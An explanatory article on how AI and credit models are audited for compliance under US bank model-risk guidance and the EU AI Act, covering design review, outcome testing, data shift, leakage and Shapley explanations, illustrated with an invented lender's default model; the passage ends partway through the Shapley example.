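# Auditing AI systems for compliance: design review and outcome testing when data change

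## What an AI compliance audit examines and what the rules require

An AI compliance audit systematically assesses whether an AI system, or the firm behind it, meets requirements written in advance. These may come from a statute, a supervisor's guidance or the firm's own policy. The auditor may be an employee from another department, a hired consultant or a public authority. Much of the method predates current AI. The US supervisor of national banks published an examination guide for credit scoring models in 1997, and European product law has long required manufacturers to show that goods such as medical devices meet safety requirements before selling them. Auditors now apply these methods to models that nobody can read line by line, and in Europe they will do so under a new statute.

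*Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) defines auditing as a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with relevant principles, regulations or norms. The paper interprets the first draft of the European Union's AI Act as a plan for auditing under another name. According to the paper, an auditor has to know what is being evaluated, which metrics apply and who is responsible for each step. The metrics are the main difficulty, because AI laws tend to name qualities such as accuracy and robustness without setting numerical values for them.

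A test is narrower than an audit. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026), a test produces observations about how a system behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective and specify the limits of that judgement. So a model can pass every test its developers ran and still fail an audit, for instance because they tested it only on customers unlike the ones it now serves. A failed test also may not change the auditor's conclusion if the failure lies outside the use that the firm claims for the model.

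### The loan example

The example calculations use an invented lender whose model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within 12 months. The model is gradient-boosted, which means the software fits a small decision tree to past loans, fits a second tree to the errors that remain, and repeats the process until it has several hundred trees. It then adds up their contributions to make a prediction. Although each tree is easy to read, the combination makes this a complex model, one whose workings a person cannot follow by reading its formula.

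The lender keeps 10,000 past loans out of the training data as a test sample. The mean predicted probability of default in that sample is 4%, or about 400 expected defaults. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability is above a cut-off. A case is misclassified if the lender refuses a borrower who would have repaid or approves one who defaults.

| Borrowers | Loans in the test sample | Misclassified loans | Error rate |
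|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 8,000 | 640 | 8% |
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 360 | 18% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The overall error rate of 10% doesn't show that self-employed borrowers, who hold a fifth of the loans, account for 36% of the errors. It is also higher than the rate a lender would get by approving everyone. If about 400 of the borrowers do default, that lender would make only 400 errors, or 4%. At least 600 of the model's 1,000 errors must then be refusals of people who would have repaid. Using the model can still be good business, since one default may cost more than several good customers bring in. An error rate alone therefore cannot settle whether the model is acceptable. Somebody has to decide which errors matter and how many are too many, and an auditor has to ask who decided and on what grounds.

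### Three kinds of evidence in US bank supervision

US bank supervisors supplied much of the vocabulary for this work. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance covered model risk management, the practice of controlling harm from wrong or misused models, and divided model checking into evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

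The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve sent out under a cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). On the same day, the OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk and the 1997 guide to credit scoring (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the same elements.

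Conceptual soundness means that a model's design, including its purpose, data, assumptions and method, is justified for its intended use. Under SR 26-2, a validator (someone independent of the developers who tests the model) assesses and documents the main modelling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgements, data selection, model construction and the tests developers ran during development. For the loan model, the validator would want to know why the developers chose those training years and a 12-month horizon, and whether 2,000 self-employed borrowers are enough to support decisions about that group.

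Outcome testing, which US supervisors call outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. It can take place during development, in regular reports or as a separate exercise such as back-testing, in which the validator runs the model on past cases and checks its predictions against the known results. The bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model if testing finds errors or persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds.

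Ongoing monitoring repeats such checks once the model is in use. The agencies say that new products, different clients, changing market conditions and data that are no longer relevant can undermine a model that was sound at launch.

These kinds of evidence catch different faults, which is why all of them are requested. If the lender trained its model only on years of low unemployment, the model may do very well in an outcome test on loans from those years, but a reader of the design documents would spot the gap before any loan went bad. If a programmer has swapped two input columns, reading the documents won't reveal the mistake, even if they are impeccable, but comparing the model's predictions with real defaults probably will.

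How much of this a bank should do depends on the model's materiality, which the agencies derive from its exposure (how large a portfolio its output affects) and its purpose. A model that decides most of a lender's consumer loans warrants rigorous work, while a minor one may need little more than to be listed and occasionally checked. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and standing to get a model changed. In their view, the quality of validation depends more on how rigorous the review is than on which department carries it out.

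In SR 26-2, the agencies write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical for other models". Interpretability measures estimate how a model uses its inputs. Benchmarking compares the model with another one, built or borrowed for the same task, to see where they disagree. These alternatives matter a great deal for complex models such as the loan model. An older credit model might rest on an equation that an economist wrote and could defend term by term. In a gradient-boosted model, the software finds the relations in the data, so there is little theory to evaluate apart from the choice of inputs and settings.

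But this concession is about feasibility. The agencies do not claim that an interpretability measure or a comparison model proves as much as a sound theory would. They also do not name a method, set a threshold, or explain how to decide which models belong in which group. A bank has to justify its own choices on these points, and its validator has to judge that justification.

### What "compliance" means under guidance

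SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies that issued it state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope. The law firm Davis Polk describes it as more principles-based than the previous guidance.

A footnote in the guidance still allows supervisors to act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from insufficient management of model risk. So supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may criticize it heavily if a neglected model leads to serious losses or unlawful lending. The guidance leaves open how much examiners would rely on it when deciding what counts as unsound, and there has been little time to find out.

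The claim that a bank "complies with SR 26-2" has no strict meaning. An auditor can check whether the bank follows its own model risk policy, including any performance thresholds it has set, and whether its models break laws that apply regardless of the guidance, such as the ban on discrimination in lending. An auditor can also report that the bank's practice fits the principles of the guidance, but should make clear that this is a weaker statement. The position may change again, as the OCC has announced that the agencies plan to request information on model risk, particularly banks' use of AI.

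### Binding law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on providers, roughly the firms that develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own names. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, the maximum fine for breaching the relevant duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are AI components of products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I of the Act), and others have a sensitive use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan among high-risk uses, so the loan model would fall under Annex III if the lender used it in the EU.

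Article 15 is the Act's central text on performance. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a page in its online guide to the Act, providers must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

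None of these requirements specifies a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider must test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The provider therefore chooses its own pass mark, but must do so before it sees the results. The invented lender could set a limit of 12% on overall misclassification and meet it comfortably, even with an error rate of 18% among the self-employed. An auditor must judge whether such a limit suits the purpose of deciding who gets a loan, because testing cannot establish that. In 2021, Mökander and colleagues urged legislators to turn the draft's vague concepts into verifiable criteria, but the final Act still uses the word "appropriate" for accuracy and robustness.

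#### Who does the checking

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must put it through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedures. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control. For AI in products that safety law already covers, the provider follows the procedure in that law, which may require an outside assessor.

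Only providers of biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III) may choose between assessment procedures, and only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where those serve instead, common specifications. They may then use either internal control or assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a public authority. If no such standards or specifications exist, or the provider has not applied them in full, it must use a notified body.

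The lender could therefore put the loan model on the EU market after assessing it itself. It would need documents and test results to support its assessment, since the authorities can request them later, but no outsider would have to review them first. This was the other weakness Mökander and colleagues identified in the draft, and they called for stronger institutional safeguards around internal checks. As a remedy, the Commission can extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

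A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. The Act also requires monitoring after release.

#### The postponement and the missing standards

None of these duties binds a high-risk provider yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026 Parliament and Council adopted an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators explained in the preamble that standards, guidance and the national authorities needed to enforce the rules had all been delayed.

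The preamble also clarifies a grace period. A provider that lawfully puts at least one unit of a system on the market or into service before the relevant date may do the same with other units of that type and model without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change in design ends the exemption. Oddly, a lender that launches its model in time and leaves it alone stays exempt however much its customers or the economy change, but loses the exemption if it redesigns the model to keep up. The preamble does not settle whether retraining the same design on newer loans would count as a significant change.

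When a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August 2025 deadline set in a revised request.

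The Commission announced the publication of the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The other standards were then still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or robustness. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed.

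### Robustness claims and access

The law sets no pass mark and the standards are unfinished, so an auditor can best avoid vagueness by making the provider state precisely what it promises. Owotogbe and colleagues call such a statement a robustness claim. It specifies the system, the behaviour of interest, the condition under which that behaviour must hold, and the acceptance criterion, which is the threshold a test result must meet. They took these concepts from a review of 74 studies, and nobody has yet measured how well their wider list of audit requirements works in real audits. The definition of a claim is still useful because auditors can use it to identify promises that no test result could contradict.

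"The loan model is robust to changes in our customer base" is too vague to test. A testable version could be that, at the present cut-off, the 12-month default model misclassifies no more than 12% of loans when self-employed borrowers make up 30% of the total instead of 20%. This version specifies the system (the model), the behaviour (misclassification), the condition (the new customer mix) and the acceptance criterion (no more than 12%). A validator can try to refute it, and can also see that it limits only the overall rate and so protects no particular group.

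A claim applies only to the condition it specifies. Evidence that the loan model can handle more self-employed customers does not show whether it can handle a failure in a credit bureau's data feed. A claim about the trained model alone may also be true without establishing that the system's decisions are sound, because a fault in the feed or in the code that prepares the inputs can ruin decisions even when the model works perfectly.

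What an auditor can establish also depends on access.

- With black-box access the auditor can only query the system and observe its outputs. For the loan model that means submitting applications, real or made up, and reading the probabilities that come back.
- With white-box access the auditor can also inspect parameters and internal computations, in this case every split in every tree.
- Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the firm's internal test results.

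These kinds of access provide different information, so they can't simply be ranked from less to more. A validator with white-box access to several hundred decision trees may learn less about the design from them than from a ten-page memo on how the developers chose the training data. Black-box access alone is not enough for outcome testing, because a query returns only a prediction, and the lender holds the records of who defaulted. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology from banks that buy their models, but say the principles still apply. The bank is left to learn what it can about the vendor's design and test the outputs against its own results.

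### Data shift and corrupted data

Most of the conditions in robustness claims concern data. Data shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Write *x* for the inputs, here the facts about an applicant, and *y* for the outcome, default or repayment. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) · P(*x* | *y*)

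Here P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that an applicant with given characteristics defaults, and P(*x* | *y*) is the distribution of characteristics among defaulters or among repayers. The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*) while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, the lender advertises to freelancers and the self-employed share of applicants rises, but each type of applicant defaults as often as before. Label shift is a change in P(*y*) while P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Defaults might become twice as common, while the people who default have the same profile as earlier defaulters. Concept shift is a change in P(*y* | *x*) itself. If interest rates rise, an income that once comfortably covered a given debt might no longer be enough, so the same application now carries a different risk.

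Label shift and concept shift can both change P(*y* | *x*), the probability of default for a given applicant. When defaults become more common overall, this probability generally rises too, by Bayes' rule. If the change in overall frequency explains the whole movement, the change is label shift, and correcting the predicted probabilities for the new frequency may be enough. If it does not, there is concept shift, and the model has learned relations that no longer hold. A new mix of applicants is visible in the application forms straight away, but a changed relation between inputs and default becomes visible only as outcomes arrive, which can take a year for this model.

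Using a model can also cause data to shift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops in which a model's outputs alter the data it later receives. For example, a lender that refuses most self-employed applicants collects few new records of how self-employed people repay, so its next model has little new data about them.

Corrupted data are inputs or labels that are wrong, noisy or missing because of faults in measurement or processing, not because the borrowers have changed. For example, a clerk might enter monthly income in the field for annual income, or software might read blanks in a credit bureau's feed as zero debt. A delay in booking payments can also corrupt labels by making a borrower who paid on time look like a defaulter.

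Some cases are close to the boundary between corrupted data and shift. The same 2025 paper gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, which changes the format or presentation of the images. The patients are the same and nothing is broken, but the model receives different data, and the paper classifies this as a shift. On a plain reading, Article 15 covers both problems. Its requirement of resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" fits corrupted data most directly, and its duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle fits shift. Auditors also have a practical reason to distinguish the two, because they need different remedies. Retraining on recent loans is often the right response when borrowers have really changed, but if the records are faulty, retraining on them builds the fault into the next model.

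## Reviewing the documents that justify a design

To review conceptual soundness, the validator first requests the documents in which the developers explain what the model is for and why they built it as they did, then looks for choices that nobody justified or that the facts contradict. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies devote two sentences to documentation and do not prescribe its contents. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) is far more detailed. Galdon Clavell wrote it for the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and linked its questions to articles of EU data protection law. Her views are not necessarily the Board's. Validators outside Europe can use most of the questions too.

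### Intended use and decision

The validator starts with the statement of intended use, which should name the decision, the people it affects and how the model's output is used to make it. Galdon Clavell would also look for the thresholds at which staff act on an output, and for situations where the developers advise against using the system. For the loan model, one sentence might be enough: the lender uses the estimated probability of default within 12 months to refuse applicants above a cut-off.

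The model fails this step if the lender actually uses it for something else. Suppose the pricing department now sets interest rates from the same probabilities. The developers trained the model on loans at the old rates, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that charging a borrower more based on a prediction can itself lower the chance of repayment. The probabilities may therefore mislead the pricing department even if they are good enough for refusing applicants. Under SR 26-2, a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider extra analysis of the new use.

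### The target variable

The target variable is the quantity the model learns to predict. It usually stands in for something the developers care about but cannot measure directly, such as creditworthiness or job performance. The validator asks for the exact definition of the target and why the developers chose it over alternatives. The model fails the review if the target represents what they care about less accurately for some people than for others and the developers never checked for this.

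A case from US health care shows how much can depend on this choice. Hospitals use commercial risk scores to select patients with complex illnesses for care management programmes, which provide extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, inputs and target of one widely used algorithm, along with patient records from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm's inputs were a year of insurance claims, without race, and its target was the patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

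The algorithm forecast costs well but understated how ill Black patients were, because they generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same costs in both groups. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26%. To explain the difference in costs, the researchers point to barriers to getting care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

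To measure the effect on access, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients in both groups were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could match that, because the simulation uses illnesses that a model would have to predict. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models that differed only in their target and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

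| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on a measure that matches its target, so a firm that tests only on costs will conclude that the cost model is best. The models differ modestly in predictive performance, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

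An ordinary outcome test would have cleared this algorithm. The Society of Actuaries had included it in an evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, which also scored how well they predicted costs. A validator could have suspected bias from the line in the design documents that named the target, if they also knew that US health care spends less on Black patients with equal needs. Researchers had known this for at least two decades, according to Obermeyer and colleagues. But the documents could only have raised the suspicion, and measuring the gap still required health records.

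In the loan example, the target leaves out every default after the twelfth month. If the loans run for three years, a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as a success. The validator would ask for defaults by month on older loans. If many defaults come in the second and third years, and especially if these late defaults are more common among the self-employed, the 12-month target is wrong for deciding who gets a three-year loan.

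### Data selection and origin

The validator requests a record that traces the data from source to training file, including the dates, each exclusion and the number of records it removed. Galdon Clavell would also want evidence that the developers justified their choice of sources and compared the sample with the population the system will serve. A model fails if the sample leaves out people the model will be used to make decisions about.

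The lender knows how a loan turned out only if it granted the loan, so neither the training data nor the 10,000 test loans include anyone it refused. The loan model's 10% error rate was therefore measured only on past borrowers, not on the full range of applicants. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem at Upstart, a US company whose machine learning model helps decide on loans, and argue that nobody can measure a model's performance accurately on data selected in this way. The lender could approve a small random group of applicants it would normally refuse and see how they repay. If it won't do this, the validator can reasonably restrict the model to applicants who resemble past borrowers.

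More data does not necessarily help. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for US courts, used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted the tool, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. Wang and colleagues report that the tool's thresholds therefore led to too many detentions there.

### Assumptions and permitted inputs

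The validator then asks for a list of the model's assumptions and a data dictionary that gives each input's meaning and source, the date its value becomes known, and the reason for allowing it.

Developers easily overlook that past records reflect how institutions treated people, as well as what those people were like. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of readmission. Patients with asthma had done well because doctors were more likely to send them to intensive care. The loan model could contain the same mistake. If the lender used to require a guarantor from applicants with short credit histories, those applicants may rarely have defaulted, and the model will treat a short history as a sign of safety. Once the lender drops that requirement, a short history will no longer indicate a safe loan.

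Inputs can also act as proxies, or stand-ins, for characteristics the lender may not use, such as race. Galdon Clavell would look for an analysis of these proxies. Deleting the forbidden column is not enough, since the health-care algorithm excluded race and still disadvantaged Black patients because of the target it was built to predict.

The dates in the data dictionary help expose leakage. In its simplest form, leakage means that the training data contain information the model will not have in use. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 test loans end in default, and one field in the lender's data shows whether the collections department ever contacted the borrower. The field is positive for 380 of the defaulters and for 100 of the 9,600 others. A rule that refuses everyone with a positive entry makes 120 errors on the test sample (20 missed defaulters and 100 wrongly refused borrowers), a rate of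 1.2%. But the field is always empty for new applicants, because collections staff do not call people who have no loan yet. The rule therefore approves everyone, and the error rate is 4%. Testing on the sample can't reveal this, because the sample contains the same field. A validator who checks the data dictionary for when staff fill in the field will see the problem.

The checklists in *Auditing AI systems in practice*, a chapter for engineers and privacy officers, cover the less obvious case where an event happens before the training date but the data arrive later. For example, a credit bureau might not report a payment missed in March until May. If developers train a model on the completed file, the model uses information that nobody had in April.

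Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) show how common such mistakes are among professional researchers in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. They collected 22 reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't measure how often errors occur, because Kapoor and Narayanan started from reviews that had already found problems. They regard the 2023 figure as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

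Kapoor and Narayanan use the word leakage broadly and distinguish eight types in three families:

- The developers fail to keep training and test data apart. They may have no test set at all, process both sets together, choose inputs by looking at both, or leave duplicates in the two sets.
- The model uses an input it has no business using. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
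- The test data do not represent the cases about which the developers make their claim. The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same people, or leave out the difficult cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan also closely examined civil war prediction, where political scientists had reported that complex models did far better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They found 12 papers that properly separated training and test data and had complete code and data. Four of these reported that complex models were better, and only those four contained leakage. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of them, and in the fourth the lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC here is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it did not, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

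### Rejected alternatives, tests and stated limits

The record of what the developers tried and dropped shows whether they needed a complex model. Galdon Clavell would expect the record to name the rejected algorithms and to compare the chosen system with better-tested ones that pose less risk to people's rights. The loan model fails this check if the developers never tried anything simpler, or if its advantage is too small or uncertain to justify a formula that nobody can read. According to Wang and colleagues, the credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than regression, and kept regression because people could interpret it.

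A small test set can make one model look better than another when it is not. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined a civil war model with a reported AUC of 0.85. Its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. The model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty for such comparisons.

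The validator requests the plan for the developmental tests and all the results, including the bad ones. SR 26-2 mentions tests on data kept out of training, out-of-time tests (on data from a later period than the training data), comparisons of alternative assumptions, and a critical review of data quality. A model fails if its developers used the test sample to choose its settings or set the pass mark after seeing the results. A fault in how they split the data is harder to spot. If the lender divided its records by loan and not by borrower, a customer with two loans could appear in both the training data and the test sample. The test would then partly measure how well the model performs on customers already in its training data, when the lender wants to know how well it performs on new ones.

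The last item to review is the statement of limitations. Upstart acknowledges that it cannot assure accurate predictions in adverse economic conditions. That is honest and probably true of every credit model, but a validator needs to know which conditions would make the lender stop relying on the model, and what the lender would do instead. A stated limitation should fail review if the documents don't say what the lender will do about it. To pass, the loan model's documents would have to disclose the 18% error rate among self-employed borrowers and state a response, such as having a loan officer review every refusal in that group.

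### Whether to predict at all

A model might pass all these steps and still be a bad idea. Wang and colleagues argue this about what they call predictive optimization, in which an organisation uses machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. The loan model fits this definition.

Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws in predictive optimization. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The target may not match the real concern. The data in use may differ from the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Error rates differ between groups in ways that technical changes cannot remove. A real right of appeal costs so much that it cancels the promised savings. People learn to game the inputs. They argue that these flaws come from the modelling process itself, so better engineering will not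 remove them. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate until its developer has justified it against each flaw. In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning that it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, among them Upstart and the health-care algorithm. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. Because they chose the eight for their importance and range, the cases show that the flaws are common in consequential systems, not that they are unavoidable. Most of the evidence on Upstart is partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to companies' secrecy.

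The health-care algorithm is also a test of the claim that the flaws are hard to fix. Wang and colleagues use it as an example of a mismatched target and hold that some mismatch will always remain. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from the same algorithm that such biases "are fixable", and their 84% reduction supports them. Both can be right, since 7,758 excess conditions remained. But the size of the remaining gap is more useful to an auditor deciding whether a particular mismatch is tolerable than the claim that some gap will always remain.

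Defenders of prediction can reply that the human process it replaces may be worse. Wang and colleagues concede much of this, describing human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, shares its shortcomings or causes other serious harm. The dispute is then about the facts of each application.

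The evidence so far does not consistently favour either algorithms or human judgement. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final decision on many patients and could have corrected the algorithm. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random and 26.9% if they had been selected by predicted illness within the same score bands. Selecting by predicted illness would therefore have raised the Black share far more than the doctors did, but the doctors had seen the algorithm's output, so the comparison does not measure their unaided judgement. In criminal justice, Wang and colleagues cite research in which people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. This undermines the claim that the software is better than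 people, without showing that it is worse.

Machine learning has alternatives besides human judgement. Wang and colleagues mention short scoring formulas that staff can work out by hand, which are nearly as accurate as machine learning in a range of tasks. They also suggest fixed eligibility rules, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lender could compare the loan model with a scoring formula without much effort.

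A lender would have difficulty comparing the model with its own loan officers. It can count the defaults among the loans they approved, but it will never know how many of the people they turned away would have repaid. When nobody can make the comparison, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues put that burden on developers, which protects people from untested software but also shields an old process whose errors nobody recorded. Their argument seems most persuasive where people cannot avoid the decision and it can do them great harm, as with detention before trial. They accept a lower bar for private firms whose customers can go elsewhere, unless the decisions are highly consequential. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and the same three colleagues co-authored, examines the gap between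 predicting an outcome and acting on it.

An auditor can do only a limited amount about any of this. The AI Act permits credit scoring, so an auditor cannot fail the loan model merely for making predictions about people. Galdon Clavell admits that an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Her checklist still comes close to that question. It covers whether the organisation considered other options and recorded why it abandoned the earlier method, and a lender with no answer on these points has not justified its design.

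### What documents cannot show

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards. Good records can provide much of that capacity even if nobody can explain the model's inner workings. However, the paper reports that developers' documentation is often incomplete and substandard. Developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow and optional, particularly the records of how they gathered and processed data. When those records are poor, auditors have little chance of noticing irregular processing or biased samples. The studies behind these findings date from 2019 to 2024, so they cannot show whether the AI Act's documentation duties will improve the records once those duties apply.

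Complete documents can also be wrong. The four flawed civil war papers had appeared in leading journals, and on the Princeton University website Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers. They found the errors by going through the code. They propose model info sheets, on which researchers answer 21 questions about how they avoided each type of leakage. In their test on the four papers, truthful and competent answers would have exposed every error. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data, and that a wrong answer may give reviewers false assurance. A precise written answer is still useful because someone can later prove it wrong.

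A validator should therefore check some of the written claims against the things they describe. For the loan model, the validator could trace 50 records back to the original application forms, or retrain the model without a suspicious input to see how far its test score falls. If removing one field out of a hundred makes the score fall sharply, that field may reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict.

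Such checks are often impossible with a bought model because the vendor may withhold the necessary information. In SR 26-2, the agencies still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness, design and development data, but they do not explain how to do so if the vendor refuses to share that information. When the code is inaccessible, Galdon Clavell suggests reverse engineering or a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A small lender is unlikely to have the expertise for either.

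Relying on a vendor's figures is risky. In 2017 Epic, a large US health software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wang and colleagues report that a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63, and that Epic later stopped selling the tool in its one-size-fits-all form. A hospital with good outcome records could have discovered the shortfall without seeing the design, but not a badly chosen target, because its test would have used the same target. If a vendor will not disclose what its model predicts and whose data it was trained on, the validator should record conceptual soundness as not assessed, however good the test results are.

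## Looking inside complex models with explanations and comparison models

The design documents can justify how the developers built the loan model, but they cannot show which relationships the software found in the data. To find those relationships, a validator can use the substitutes given in SR 26-2, which are interpretability measures and benchmarking against a comparison model. Many interpretability measures are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after training to account for a model's output. Either check can reveal something about what the loan model does, but the validator still has to judge whether a lender should make decisions that way.

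### Shapley values

UK financial firms use feature importance scores and SHAP more than any other explanation methods, according to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite the survey in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute.

SHAP divides a single prediction among the model's inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrowing a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of input *i* is

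φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the right-hand bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added. The fraction weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

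Suppose the loan model had only two inputs, income and debt, and the applicant had a low income and high debt. The table shows two models the lender might be using.

| | Interacting model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 2% | 2% |
| Low income alone | 5% | 7% |
| High debt alone | 4% | 6% |
| Both | 11% | 11% |
| Shapley value of income | 5 points | 5 points |
| Shapley value of debt | 4 points | 4 points |

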